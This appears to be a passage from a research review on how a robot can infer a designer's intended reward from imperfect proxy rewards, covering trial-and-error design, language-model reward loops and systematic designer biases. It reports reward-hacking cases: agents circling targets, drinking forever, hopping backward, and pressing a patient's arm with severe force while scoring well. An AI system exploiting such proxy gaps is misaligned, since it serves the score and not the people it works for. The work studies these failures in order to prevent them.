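3. literal human, literal robot
4. literal human, pedagogic robot

Each pair does at least as well as the one below it, which can be proved in three steps. First, the pedagogic robot is by definition the best response to a pedagogic human, so replacing it with a literal robot cannot help. Second, a pedagogic human does at least as well with the literal robot as a literal human does. Third, the literal robot is the best response to a literal human, so replacing it with a pedagogic robot cannot help. The literal robot therefore has the better worst case, although in theory the pedagogic robot is still the better partner for a human who really is pedagogic.

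The researchers tested this on demonstrations that Mark Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people. Participants crossed a grid with three colors of tile. Each color could be safe or make them lose two points, so there were eight possible rewards. In one condition, participants were asked only to score well. In the other, they were also told that a learner would watch and that they would earn the learner's points too. As the theory predicts, the pedagogic robot did worse with literal people than the literal robot did with pedagogic people. But the literal robot also did slightly better than the pedagogic robot with people who were trying to teach, though not significantly.

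One reason is that people who try to teach don't do it consistently. The pedagogic model fit only 70% of the participants in the teaching condition better than the literal model did. In a simulation of this mixture, the pedagogic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. The pedagogic robot still scored higher, so inconsistent teaching explains only part of the result. Giving the pedagogic robot a model that predicted people's actions better did not help either. Milli and Dragan prove that better prediction can even make inference worse, because a model can become more accurate on actions that only one true reward could explain, where the robot needs no help, and less accurate on ambiguous ones.

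Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, are more optimistic. They look for an equilibrium in which the human acts with the robot's interpretation in mind and the robot interprets her actions accordingly. In their simulation, a human and a robot cook one of four recipes, and only the human knows which. With a β of 5 for the human, the pair made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% when the human ignored the robot's inferences and the robot assumed that she did. With a β of 1, the figures fell to 29% and 24%. The simulated humans followed the robot's model of them exactly, unlike the people in Milli and Dragan's data.

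Fisac and colleagues also warn that there may be more than one equilibrium. If a human has a blue button and a red one, pressing blue can mean "fetch the blue object" or "fetch the red object", as long as the human and the robot expect the same meaning. The running example has two equilibria when the designer considers both maps. In one, SG means "avoid grass, and be careful with anything I haven't mentioned", as in the table above. In the other, SG means that lava is fine, and a designer who minds lava writes SGL. The second is slightly better, because someone who minds only grass can get exactly what she wants.

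Neither SG nor the maps show which convention the designer had in mind. If she minds lava and relies on the robot's caution, but the robot follows the other convention, it drives over the lava and she loses seven points. In the opposite mix-up, she doesn't mind lava but the robot takes an unnecessary detour, and she loses three. Milli and Dragan's ranking doesn't cover either mix-up, because it assumes that a pedagogic human knows how the literal robot will interpret her.

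## How can a designer who works by trial and error be modeled?

The noisy optimizer chooses among all the available proxies at once, as if she already knew how each would make the robot behave. Most designers find this out by writing a reward, training the robot on it, watching the behavior, then changing the reward and training again. The proxy they end up with is the last one they wrote, so it depends on where they started, what they happened to try and when they stopped.

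### How common trial and error is

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) reviews 19 publications that used reinforcement learning to drive cars. For eight of them, the researchers described how they had designed the reward, and all eight rewards were designed by trial and error. The researchers set up a weighted sum of features, then changed the weights or the features by hand until they were satisfied with how the car drove.

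Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners who had recently designed a reward function, and 22 of them (92%) had used trial and error on their latest one. Fifteen drew on someone else's reward function for their first draft. Thirteen changed the reward because the agent's performance leveled off too low, and seven changed it to close a loophole.

The same researchers then watched 30 experts spend an hour on the Hungry-Thirsty task. All but two tried more than one reward, and the average was 4.1 different rewards each. The available algorithms could all learn from the true reward, so nobody had to revise it just to make learning possible.

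These samples are small and come mostly from research groups, but their results agree. Studies that follow practitioners through the whole process have even smaller samples. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), for example, 11 practitioners tuned reward weights from scratch for a simulated lunar lander.

### Stopping at the first reward that works

Two simple process models on the training map illustrate why the search matters. Neither is based on data. In the first, the designer is a satisficer who tries S, then SG, then SGL, and keeps the first one that makes the robot take the route she wants.

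If the designer wants only speed, she stops at S. If she also minds grass, she sees the robot cross it, tries SG, sees the robot take the dirt road and stops. She does the same if she minds lava as well. The likelihood of SG is therefore 0 under S* and 1 under both SG* and SGL*, and the posterior is 0% for S*, 50% for SG* and 50% for SGL*.

A noisy optimizer with infinite β gives the same posterior, but she would write SGL half the time if she minded grass. The satisficer never writes it, because SG has already solved every problem she can see. The designer of the flight-buying program in *Active Inverse Reward Design* works this way. Her first reward counts only the price. When the program buys a flight with a layover, she adds a penalty for layovers and considers the job done, so she never adds one for overnight flights.

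This designer adds a penalty only after seeing something she dislikes, so a robot that doesn't know which maps she used can learn about them from her penalties. Suppose the robot starts with even odds on "training map only" and "both maps". Under the noisy-optimizer model, receiving SGL raised the probability of "both maps" only from 50% to 52%. Under the satisficing model, the robot can be certain that she tested on both maps and minds lava, because she would never have reached SGL on the training map alone.

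The model also changes what the robot infers from SG. A designer who minds lava writes SG if she saw only the training map, and a designer who doesn't mind it writes SG whether or not she saw other maps. The posterior is 67% for SG* and 33% for SGL*, so the robot takes the detour. The noisy-optimizer model gave SGL* only 24% here, and the robot drove over the lava.

All of this depends on her starting from S. Suppose she instead inherits SGL from an earlier project and deletes penalties until the robot behaves as she wants. If she cares about grass, SGL works at once and she deletes nothing. She then keeps the earlier project's lava penalty whether or not she cares about lava.

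What we can infer from her proxy also depends on how easily she is satisfied. Suppose she accepts any behavior within two points of the best. If she starts from S, she keeps it whatever her true reward is, since the grass shortcut is at most one point worse than the dirt road. If she starts from SG, she keeps that too, because even a designer who wants only speed loses just two points. Her final proxy therefore depends only on where she started, so it gives no evidence about what she wants, and the probabilities stay at one third each.

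The driving rewards show signs of this kind of stopping. For nine of them, Knox and colleagues could compare the scores for a drive that ends in a crash halfway to the destination and a car that stays parked. Seven scored the crash higher. Their designers presumably didn't want that, but someone who tunes a reward until the car drives acceptably may never have to compare the two. The researchers found no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the published driving behavior, probably because designers would have noticed them and changed the reward. A reward tuned this way is good evidence about behavior that would have shown up in testing, but much weaker evidence about other behavior.

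### Keeping the best of a few tries

In the second process model, the designer draws k proxies at random from the menu, allowing repeats. She trains the robot on each and keeps the one that produces the behavior she likes best, breaking ties at random. Her only limitation is that she may not draw the best proxy on the menu.

On the training map, a designer who wants only speed writes SG if none of her draws is S and she happens to keep SG instead of SGL, which has probability (2/3)^k / 2. A designer who minds grass writes S only if every draw is S, so she writes SG with probability (1 − (1/3)^k) / 2.

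| Number of tries | Likelihood of SG under S* | Likelihood of SG under SG* or SGL* | Posterior on S*, SG*, SGL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| 2 | 0.222 | 0.444 | 20%, 40%, 40% |
| 4 | 0.099 | 0.494 | 9%, 45%, 45% |
| 8 | 0.020 | 0.500 | 2%, 49%, 49% |

More tries have much the same effect as a larger β. With four tries, about the average among the experts in the Hungry-Thirsty study, the posterior is nearly the same as the noisy optimizer's with β = 1.

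Best-of-k choice depends only on how the designer ranks the proxies, while the Boltzmann rule depends on how many points separate them. If the grass penalty in the true reward were 30 instead of 3, a noisy optimizer with β = 1 would almost never write S, because she would lose 28 points by doing so instead of 1. With two tries, the best-of-k designer would still write S 11% of the time, because the larger penalty doesn't change her chances of drawing each proxy. Her choices also stay the same whether the reward is measured in minutes or seconds, so k, unlike β, doesn't need to be converted.

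For a large menu without ties, the connection between the two rules is exact. Let u be the share of the menu that a proxy beats. The probability of ending up with that proxy is proportional to

u^(k − 1) = exp((k − 1) × log u)

This is the Boltzmann rule with k − 1 in place of β and log u in place of the proxy's true value.

The difference matters most when the designer tests on both maps. She loses two points by writing SG instead of S if she wants only speed, and seven by writing SG instead of SGL if she minds lava. In both cases, SG is the second-best proxy available to her.

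| Designer who tested on both maps and wrote SG | S* | SG* | SGL* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy optimizer, β = 1 | 14% | 86% | 0.1% |
| Best of 2 | 27% | 45% | 27% |
| Best of 8 | 4% | 93% | 4% |

The noisy optimizer is about 130 times as likely to make the two-point mistake as the seven-point one, but the best-of-k designer is equally likely to make either. Even with eight tries, the robot gives SGL* a probability of about 4%, because the designer may never have tried a lava penalty. Which model is more realistic depends on how the designer searches. A designer who sees the robot drive over lava would normally keep trying until it stopped doing so. She would therefore make more tries when the stakes were higher, and a fixed k would be wrong.

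Duplicate proxies affect this designer too, because they make her less likely to draw S. If ten proxies lead to the dirt road and only S leads to the grass, the posterior on S* after two tries is 29% instead of 20%.

The experts' transcripts fit neither model neatly. According to Booth and colleagues, half of the 30 experts named a specific fault in the reward at least once before changing it, so their later drafts weren't random draws. Others picked some of their numbers arbitrarily. The experts also didn't always keep their best draft, at least by an outside measure. Among 22 experts who had tried several rewards and submitted one that encoded the task in its easier layouts, 15 had tried another that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. This test used the standard algorithms in place of the experts' own, so the discarded draft may have looked worse to the expert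 who discarded it.

### Earlier drafts as evidence

A robot that has the designer's earlier drafts can guess less about her search, because the drafts show some of the proxies she considered and the changes between them show what she was reacting to. The method that He and Dragan built for choosing test environments uses a model of this search. The designer starts with a set of environments and writes a proxy that works there. Eventually she finds an environment where the proxy fails, adds that environment to the set and revises the proxy. A literal robot replaces the old reward each time, while theirs treats every version as evidence about one true reward.

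If r₁ to r_T are the successive proxies and E₁ to E_T are the growing sets of environments, the inference is

P(r* | r₁, …, r_T) ∝ P(r*) × Π P(r_t | r*, E_t)

Each factor is the noisy-optimizer likelihood, with a proxy's value summed over all the environments in the set at that time. The table applies this, with β = 1, to a designer who has already written SG for the training map.

| What she does next | S* | SG* | SGL* |
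|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 11% | 44% | 44% |
| Sees the new map, writes SGL for both | 0.1% | 3% | 96% |
| Sees the new map, keeps SG for both | 4% | 96% | 0.1% |
| Submits SG again for the training map | 3% | 48% | 48% |

In the second row, almost all the evidence about lava comes from the revision. SG and SGL are tied on the training map, so choosing SGL for both maps would have given SGL* a probability of 96% even without the first draft. The history is useful mainly because it shows that she had seen both maps. A robot that received only SGL and gave even odds to the two possible sets of maps was only 71% sure that she minded lava.

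Leaving the proxy unchanged can also be informative. In the third row, the designer sees the robot drive over lava and doesn't change the reward, which practically rules out SGL*.

The last row shows a flaw. The probability of S* drops from 11% to 3% only because the robot received the same file twice. He and Dragan treat the drafts as independent given the true reward, but a designer who edits her last draft carries its mistakes forward, and the robot counts each repeated mistake as new evidence.

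The third row has the same problem, though less obviously. The second proxy has to work on both maps, so the robot counts the evidence about grass once when she writes SG for the training map and again when she keeps it for both. This leaves S* at 4%, compared with 14% after a single SG for both maps.

A better likelihood would depend on the previous draft. If the designer always resubmits her old proxy without looking at it, the second copy is certain under every true reward, so S* stays at 11%. If she reconsiders the problem from scratch half the time, S* falls to 9%. He and Dragan also allow asking her to write a reward for the new map alone. This avoids counting any map twice, but her habits can still make the drafts depend on each other.

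Revisions that add a feature need particular care. Suppose the designer sees both maps but has no lava detector, so she writes SG. She then builds a detector and writes SGL for the same two maps. This suggests that she wanted to penalize lava all along and now can. With the correct menu for each draft, the posterior on SGL* is 96%.

He and Dragan have the robot reconsider all the earlier proxies when a feature appears, but their formula compares those proxies with alternatives that include the new feature, so it treats the first SG as a decision not to penalize lava. In this example, the posterior on SGL* would be only 3%, and the robot would drive over the lava even though the designer had just added a penalty for it. The robot needs a record of when each feature became available, as well as when the designer wrote each draft.

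In simulations of nine rounds of a lane-changing task, a robot that inferred the reward from the designer's whole history and used the average reward under its posterior had less regret than one that took the latest proxy literally. This held whether the designer wrote one reward for all the environments or one for each new environment. It also held even though the robot wrongly assumed a β of 1. The simulated designers had a β of 0.1 divided by the number of environments, because they otherwise found the true reward too quickly. But the simulated drafts came from the noisy-optimizer formula, so the experiment doesn't test the method on designers who edit their previous draft.

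The 14 robotics experts in the other experiment, all from the researchers' institution, did revise real rewards over four rounds. But the researchers did not report whether one draft predicted the mistakes in the next, which is needed to test the independence assumption.

A history of reward changes is easier to interpret if it includes the reason for each one. In the survey of practitioners, more had changed a reward to get an agent past a plateau than to close a loophole, and a bonus added to help a slow learner should be interpreted differently from a penalty for unwanted behavior. *ROOT* (2026) keeps a record of this kind, although its designers are language models. Before each revision, the system writes down which parts of the reward to preserve and which faults in the behavior to correct. It then trains a policy from scratch, describes what the policy did and notes whether the change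 had the expected effect.

### When a language model writes the drafts

Language models now carry out much of this trial and error. Eureka, an early system, has a model write a batch of reward programs from a task description and the simulator's source code. It trains a policy on each and keeps the reward whose policy has the highest task score. The model then receives statistics on how each part of that reward changed during training and uses them to write the next batch.

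*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) shows one round of this for a simulated robot arm that has to press a button. Eight rewards passed the initial code checks, but the policies they led to had success rates ranging from 0% to 89%. Eureka kept the best reward and revised it.

Lee and colleagues' Reward Design Agent (RDA) also keeps the best reward in each round, but it scores the robot's behavior from video using a vision-language model, which can interpret images as well as text. They ran it for five rounds, with four candidate rewards per round for tabletop robot arms and eight for humanoid robots.

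Other systems search differently, and their loops resemble different process models.

| System | How it selects rewards | Closest process model |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Keeps the highest task score in each batch | Best-of-k, repeated |
| RDA | Keeps the highest score from a vision-language model | Best-of-k, repeated, with another judge |
| ROSKA | Samples rewards until one beats the current best | Satisficer with rising standards |
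| REvolve | Admits a new reward to a group if it scores at least the group's average | Satisficer choosing what to keep, with many drafts in play |
| CARD | Revises one reward per round, using feedback on the last | Step-by-step revision without a choice among drafts |
| ROOT | Builds a tree of revisions and picks the best-matching behavior at the end | Best-of-k over the whole tree |

With these designers, a robot trying to interpret the result can have much more information than it would with a person. The logs can include every candidate, every score and the rule for choosing between them, so the robot doesn't have to guess the menu or k. But the candidates aren't random draws, because they reflect what the language model tends to write, and after the first round most of them are edits of an earlier winner.

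Lee and colleagues found that larger batches helped a lot. In one test, going from one candidate per round to eight raised the success rate from 0.20 to 1.0 and a separate rating of how well the behavior matched the instruction from 0.46 to 0.84. But it also took eight times as many training runs, so the test doesn't separate the benefit of comparing candidates from the benefit of trying more of them.

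The Bird's-Eye View paper separated the effect of selection from that of revision by giving Eureka a fixed budget of 16 candidates and varying the number of rounds. A single round of 16 is best-of-k, except that the draws aren't random. On seven of ten robot-arm tasks, it did about as well as several rounds of revision. On the other three, which were among the harder tasks, it did worst, so feedback between rounds helped there.

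The paper introduced a benchmark called BIRD, which runs 14 published methods in a common framework to compare them fairly. The main comparison tested six methods on 21 simulated robot tasks, with the same language model writing every reward. REvolve did best overall and fell behind only on the humanoid tasks, where RDA led. The other methods performed similarly. The researchers also tested 30 separate design choices and found that only four clearly helped, all of them fairly simple, such as summarizing the feedback. They then combined simple choices with RDA into two new methods, which ranked above all six.

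Later rounds brought smaller gains. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* suggests that this is because most rewards are weighted sums, and later revisions mainly adjust the weights without changing the structure. If so, the first successful draft influences every later version, much as an inherited reward influences a human designer's revisions. A feature missing from the last version may have been missing from the first, because nothing in the later rounds led the model to add it.

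Better behavior also didn't mean the rewards were converging on a particular function. The researchers measured how far each round's best reward was from the benchmark's own hand-written reward, using a distance that ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. In 40 comparisons, covering four methods on ten robot-arm tasks, the distance fell significantly from the first round to the last in one and rose in ten. A reward's closeness to the hand-written one also barely predicted how well the resulting policy scored. A robot would therefore be wrong to treat the last draft as the most accurate copy of the goal, since what the search improved was behavior in the tasks it tested.

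Another problem is that these loops select rewards by a score that may not capture what the person wants. Suppose someone who minds grass asks a language model for a reward, and the loop scores each robot by its travel time on the training map. A best-of-8 search, drawing at random from the three proxies, will find S 96% of the time. If a later robot mistakes S for the person's own best-of-8 choice, it will assign a 99.97% probability to her wanting only speed. A more thorough search makes the proxy better evidence about the score, but not about whether the score was right. To learn about the person, the robot needs a separate model of how she chose the score and wrote the instruction.

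The choice of score also mattered when Lee and colleagues ran RDA on their package-pushing humanoid. An early policy succeeded every time, but it leaned on the package with its torso instead of using both hands, and its score for matching the instruction was only 0.30. A loop that stopped at the first successful reward would have kept the reward that produced this policy. RDA continued because its judge evaluated each part of the task separately, and the matching score rose to 0.68.

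Even so, high scores often went with strange behavior in the BIRD experiments. Two of the researchers watched videos and rated whether the robots completed their tasks and whether they did so as a person would expect. On the humanoid tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. The researchers also wrote two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backward and one that rocked in place, and these earned comparable rewards on tasks meant to involve walking or crawling.

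In another task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. One policy scored well on the benchmark's reward but once pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause severe pain. Contact force is hard to see on video, so a judge that only watches may miss it, and so may a person. The human ratings of task completion agreed fairly closely with the benchmark scores for robot arms (a correlation of 0.78), but only weakly for assistive robots (0.36) and humanoids (0.26). These figures are rough because there were only two raters, both authors of the paper, but the examples of the hopping robot and the injured arm don't depend on them. In the running example, this would be like the judge being unable to see the lava on the map. A penalty may be missing from the reward only because nobody could see the damage.

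## What if the designer's mistakes are systematic?

A designer who misunderstands what a reward function does will make the same kind of mistake in draft after draft. Trial and error can remove the faults she notices, but not the misunderstanding. The noisy-optimizer model can't represent this pattern because it treats each choice as an independent draw, with rewards that lead to better behavior more likely to be chosen.

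*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a person who can walk to work by three routes. Route B is the best, but the person takes route A four days in a row. A Boltzmann model given the person's goal still predicts route B on the fifth day, with the same probability as on the first. The paper's alternative model assumes that people choose a whole policy once, so past choices help predict later ones. This model predicted the behavior of people playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, far more accurately than Boltzmann rationality did.

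A robot that doesn't know the goal has a worse problem, because it treats each repetition as new evidence about the goal. With the earlier designer who habitually penalized grass, the odds of SG* over S* rose from about 4 to 1 after one copy of SG to about 62 to 1 after three. If the robot instead allows a 10% chance that she has this habit and writes SG regardless of what she wants, the odds are about 2.5 to 1 after one proxy and 1.7 to 1 after three. Repetition now weakens the evidence for SG*, since a designer without the habit would probably have written SGL at least once.

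Lowering β doesn't have the same effect, because it treats the designer's errors as spread across all the proxy rewards they could choose, when the errors are all in the same direction. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) notes that a person with a systematic bias is not Boltzmann-rational for any β above zero.

### Thirty experts and a thirsty agent

The best evidence of a shared bias among designers comes from the expert study by Booth and colleagues. They recruited 30 people at four US research universities, most of them doctoral students, who had worked with reinforcement learning or passed an in-depth course on it. Each participant had an hour to choose a reward, a learning algorithm and its settings for the Hungry-Thirsty task, in which an agent can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Participants received $40, plus $10 if their agent was among the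 ten best. They spoke aloud as they worked, and the experimenter took notes.

The experts could have submitted the true reward, which gives one point for each step without hunger, but almost all of them added unnecessary shaping.

| What the experts did | Share |
|---|---|
| Shaped the reward | 97% |
| Submitted a reward that was valid in the easy layouts | 83% (25 of 30) |
| Submitted a reward that was valid in the hardest layouts | 47% (14 of 30) |
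| Passed over a draft that did clearly better with a standard algorithm | 68% (15 of 22) |
| Rated how good each state was | 83% |
| Considered how reward accumulates | about 30% |

The researchers computed the best policy for each submitted reward, using the expert's own discount factor. They counted the reward as valid in a layout if this policy avoided hunger for as many steps as the best policy for the true reward. A failure therefore reflects the reward, not a weak learner. The easy layouts had food and water in adjacent corners, and the hardest had them in opposite corners. The first 12 experts struggled with a six-by-six grid, so the other 18 used a four-by-four one. In the hardest layouts, 4 of the first 12 experts and 10 of the other 18 wrote valid rewards.

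In the transcripts, most experts gave each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst a number for how good it was. But a reinforcement learning agent adds up its reward over time, so it may earn more by staying forever in a fairly good state than by repeatedly working to reach a much better one. Booth and colleagues concluded that the experts' failure to account for this was the main cause of the invalid rewards. They note that Knox and Stone had earlier found similar short-sightedness in non-experts who trained agents by giving feedback.

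This conclusion relies on the researchers' reading of what people said in a single task. The task also encouraged rating, because a reward consisted of exactly one number for each combination of hunger and thirst. Knowing about accumulation did not always prevent mistakes. One expert, P23, warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty could lead the agent to collect points at the water instead of looking for food. Yet P23's own reward gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed in the hardest layouts for this reason.

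Later studies also found that people struggle to predict what behavior a reward will produce. In *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, 11 practitioners compared pairs of rewards for the same task and correctly identified the one that trained better agents 65% of the time. More than half of them did no better than chance. When they were given a score for how well each reward matched an expert's ranking of behaviors, they were right 93% of the time. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, agents trained on rewards that people tuned without such a score landed a simulated spacecraft on its pad in 20% of attempts, compared with 63% for rewards tuned with it. Both groups could see the total reward that their weights gave to each example landing. The groups had only five and six people, and neither study tested whether state rating caused these errors.

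In the running example, state rating might lead a designer who dislikes grass to write +1 per minute on dirt and −1 per minute on grass, because she thinks of dirt as a good place for the robot and grass as a bad one. On the training map, the robot takes the dirt road, as she wants, because it gives 4 points and crossing the grass gives −2. If a later map also has a ten-minute dirt road to the same target, a literal robot will take that road because it gives 10 points.

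The noisy-optimizer model handles this mistake well because it depends only on what the proxy makes the robot do on the training map. With the new proxy added to the menu and β = 1, the posterior is 14% S*, 43% SG* and 43% SGL*, and the shorter road is better under all three true rewards. State rating misleads this robot only if it causes bad behavior in the situations the model assumes the designer had in mind.

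### A reward for drinking forever

This is what can happen with the reward that another expert, P25, wrote:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1.0 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1.0 |

P25 reasoned that it was best to be neither hungry nor thirsty, worst to be both, and more important to avoid thirst than hunger. These judgments are sensible if the goal is for the agent to eat, since a thirsty agent can't. But Booth and colleagues found that an agent maximizes this reward by staying at the water and drinking indefinitely.

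In the hardest layout of the smaller grid, the food is nine steps from the water. An agent that stays at the water is always hungry but rarely thirsty, and it earns at least 0.18 points per step. An agent that sets out for the food has a 39% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty. Otherwise it has to turn back, losing a point per step until it drinks. If it reaches the food, it earns a point per step for about nine steps, then gets thirsty and loses points on the walk back. Over many trips it averages about −0.08 points per step, so it does better by staying at the water.

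Suppose a robot thinks the true reward is either one point per step without hunger or one point per step without thirst. It assumes that the designer had this layout in mind and chose between P25's reward and the plain reward for avoiding hunger. The plain reward would have kept the agent from hunger for about 45 steps in a 200-step episode, while P25's reward would not have kept it from hunger for any. Even with β as low as 0.1, a robot using the noisy-optimizer model is 99% sure that P25 cares about thirst and not hunger.

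A robot that expects state ratings reaches the opposite conclusion. Someone who cared only about thirst would have no reason to prefer a fed agent to a hungry one when neither was thirsty, but P25 rated the fed one 0.7 points higher. Someone who wants the agent to eat would have a reason for all four ratings, because an agent at the food that is hungry but not thirsty can eat at once, while one that has just eaten but is thirsty has to walk to the water and back before its next meal.

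The noisy-optimizer robot might also avoid its mistake by doubting that P25 had the hardest layout in mind. Food and water moved whenever an expert trained a new agent, and when the food is three steps away, eating scores about the same as drinking or slightly higher. At least 11 of the 30 experts wrote rewards that were valid in the easy layouts but not in the hardest, as if they had tested only on easy ones. Booth and colleagues see this as support for inverse reward design. However, five experts wrote rewards that failed even in the easy layouts, and limited foresight explains those failures less well.

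### Mixing reward with value

A state's value is the reward an agent can expect to collect from there onward. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund and colleagues describe a proxy that mixes the two:

c × proxy(s) + k = (1 − κ) × r*(s) + κ × V*(s)

Here r*(s) is the true reward for being in state s. V*(s) is the total reward that the best policy would collect starting from s, counting only the amount above or below its long-run average. The constants c (which is positive) and k rescale and shift the proxy without changing which policy is best. The weight κ runs from 0, for a designer who writes her true reward, to 1, for one who writes down only how promising each state is. (The paper calls this weight β.)

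Their example is the agent that passes through a costly halfway state on its way to a goal. The goal is again worth 100 points, and the average wait is again 100 steps. The halfway state is only one step from the goal, so its value is about 97 points higher than that of the common state, where the agent waits. The table shows the proxy for several values of κ, with the common state fixed at zero.

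| κ | Proxy for halfway state | Proxy for goal | Best policy for the proxy | True reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 100 | keep returning to the goal | 0.97 |
| 1% | −0.02 | 100 | keep returning to the goal | 0.97 |
| 3% | 1.9 | 100 | stay halfway | −1 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 100 | stay halfway | −1 |
| 100% | 97 | 99 | stay halfway | −1 |

The switch to the worst possible behavior comes when κ is just above 2%, so a designer who is 98% right about what to reward can still cause it. Each percentage point of κ adds about one point to the halfway state's reward, which soon exceeds the roughly one point per step earned by returning to the goal.

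Marklund and colleagues prove that this happens for any fixed κ above zero if the goal is valuable enough and the average wait is long enough. For κ = 5%, their proof requires a goal worth more than 3,600 points and an average wait of more than 60 steps, but the table shows that it can also happen when these conditions aren't met. The theorem covers only this three-state environment, but they also cite two older cases with handwritten rewards. In a boat race that rewarded hitting targets along the course, the boat went in circles hitting the same targets without finishing. A simulated bicycle that earned reward for moving closer to its goal circled the goal instead.

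The paper's learning results concern choices between trajectories. When people compare two steps from the same state, they may favor the one that leads somewhere more promising. If the learning algorithm treats these choices as depending only on the reward collected so far, it learns the value function, up to a constant, as if κ were 100%. Marklund and colleagues don't analyze handwritten rewards in this way, so using the formula to model people who write rewards extends their work. They also warn that an exact mixture is probably too strict a definition for real settings.

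P25's reward gives some idea of how the extension might work. The table compares it with the true reward and with values for an agent standing at the food, nine steps from water. Each column is shifted so that the worst state scores zero, and P25's numbers are also divided by 0.65.

| State | True reward | Value | Mixture with κ = 26% | P25, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hungry, thirsty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
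| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | 7.7 | 2 | 2 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 8.7 | 3 | 3.1 |

The match is weaker evidence than it looks, because the shift, the scale and κ can make any three of the four numbers fit. It tests only whether P25 gave the same bonus for having eaten with and without thirst, and the two bonuses were close, at 0.65 and 0.70. A designer with κ = 0 who truly valued freedom from thirst twice as much as freedom from hunger would write the same numbers.

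### Treating a bonus as evidence about means

According to *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), most shaping in practice uses improvised bonuses for subgoals, such as +0.2 for picking up a key. A robot can interpret such a bonus by using the mixture formula to test candidate true rewards. For each candidate, it computes the value of every state, mixes the reward with those values and checks whether the result matches the proxy.

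In the three-state example, suppose the designer gives the halfway state 3.9 points and the goal 100. What the robot infers depends on the κ it assumes:

- At κ = 0, she likes the halfway state for its own sake.
- At κ = 4%, she is practically indifferent to it, and rewards it because it leads to the goal.
- At κ = 5%, it costs her a point each time, which she accepts in order to reach the goal.

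The robot doesn't need the exact κ to behave well. Any assumed value above 3% leads it to keep returning to the goal. *Human irrationality* (2021) found something similar in simulations of people who demonstrate behavior. Assuming Boltzmann noise led to poor inferences about short-sighted people, but assuming the right kind of bias often helped greatly, even with the wrong parameters. Assuming too large a κ can still do harm if the robot has a choice of routes. At κ = 10%, it would infer a penalty of almost six points for passing through the halfway state, and it might detour to avoid that state.

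The bonus is also evidence about which actions the designer thinks lead to which outcomes. If doors normally need keys, a designer who wants the door open might give a bonus for picking up a key. In that case, a robot that finds the door already open can leave the key alone. But a designer who collects keys might give the same bonus, so the robot needs other evidence to tell the two apart. A series of bonuses can help. If they rise steadily toward the door, they look like estimates of value, since a collector would have no reason to reward a key more for being close to a door.

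A designer can use value in the reward without causing these problems. One way is to add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) for each move from state s to state s′, where Φ is any score for states and γ is the discount factor. If Φ is set to value and γ is close to 1, the agent gains about 97 points when it enters the halfway state from the common state, but next to nothing for staying there. State rating goes wrong because it rewards a promising position again at every step. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* proves that adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) leaves the ranking of all possible behaviors unchanged, as long as the behaviors all start from the same distribution of states and continue indefinitely.

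Rating actions is safer than rating states. An action's advantage is its value minus the value of the best action available, so the best action always scores zero. In the halfway state, moving on has an advantage of 0 and staying has an advantage of about −2. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) studies the effects of using advantage as if it were reward. Marklund and colleagues report that the exact advantage function preserves the best policy, but agents trained on learned approximations of it did poorly. The robot therefore needs information about what kind of rating the designer was giving before it runs the formula backward.

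Designers can also separate means from ends themselves. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) suggest listing a task's objectives and repeatedly asking why each one matters, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimize time" and "avoid tolls" becomes "minimize cost". Their method still allows shaping terms if the agent can't learn without them, but a robot with the designer's list would know which terms were there for shaping.

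### Beliefs the designer may have wrong

The value of a state depends on how the world works, but a designer can only rate states by how she thinks it works. Suppose she believes that an unlocked door is locked, so she rewards picking up the key. A robot that knows the door is unlocked, and assumes that she knew too, sees that the key doesn't help her get anything she wants. It therefore concludes that she likes keys for their own sake. It would not have made this mistake if it had known that she thought the door was locked.

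*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives a similar example for people who compare trajectories. Someone wants a robot on a grid to reach a treasure quickly, and prefers that it move left because they wrongly believe that leaving the grid on the left brings it back on the right, near the treasure. If the robot knows that the grid does not wrap around and assumes that the person knows this too, it infers a large reward at the left end.

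The more a false belief changes what a person would do, the more damage it does. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) simulated demonstrators who underestimated the chance that a move would go astray. The robot's inferences got worse as the demonstrators' beliefs became less accurate, but small changes in behavior caused only small errors. In simulations from *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018), standard inverse reinforcement learning failed to recover accurate rewards from people with false beliefs about how their actions worked. It succeeded once the researchers inferred those beliefs from behavior and built them into the model. Neither paper used written rewards, but these depend on the designer's beliefs in the same way.

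Marklund and Van Roy avoid having to know the person's beliefs in advance. They assume that a person scores a trajectory by its total reward plus their own estimate, right or wrong, of what will follow from the final state. The robot learns the rewards and the estimates as two separate functions. They tested this with two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a five-by-five grid. One of them believed the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The robot recovered the same reward from both people, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons from each to do so reasonably accurately. It learned faster when the two trajectories in a comparison ended in the same state, because the person's estimates of the future then canceled out.

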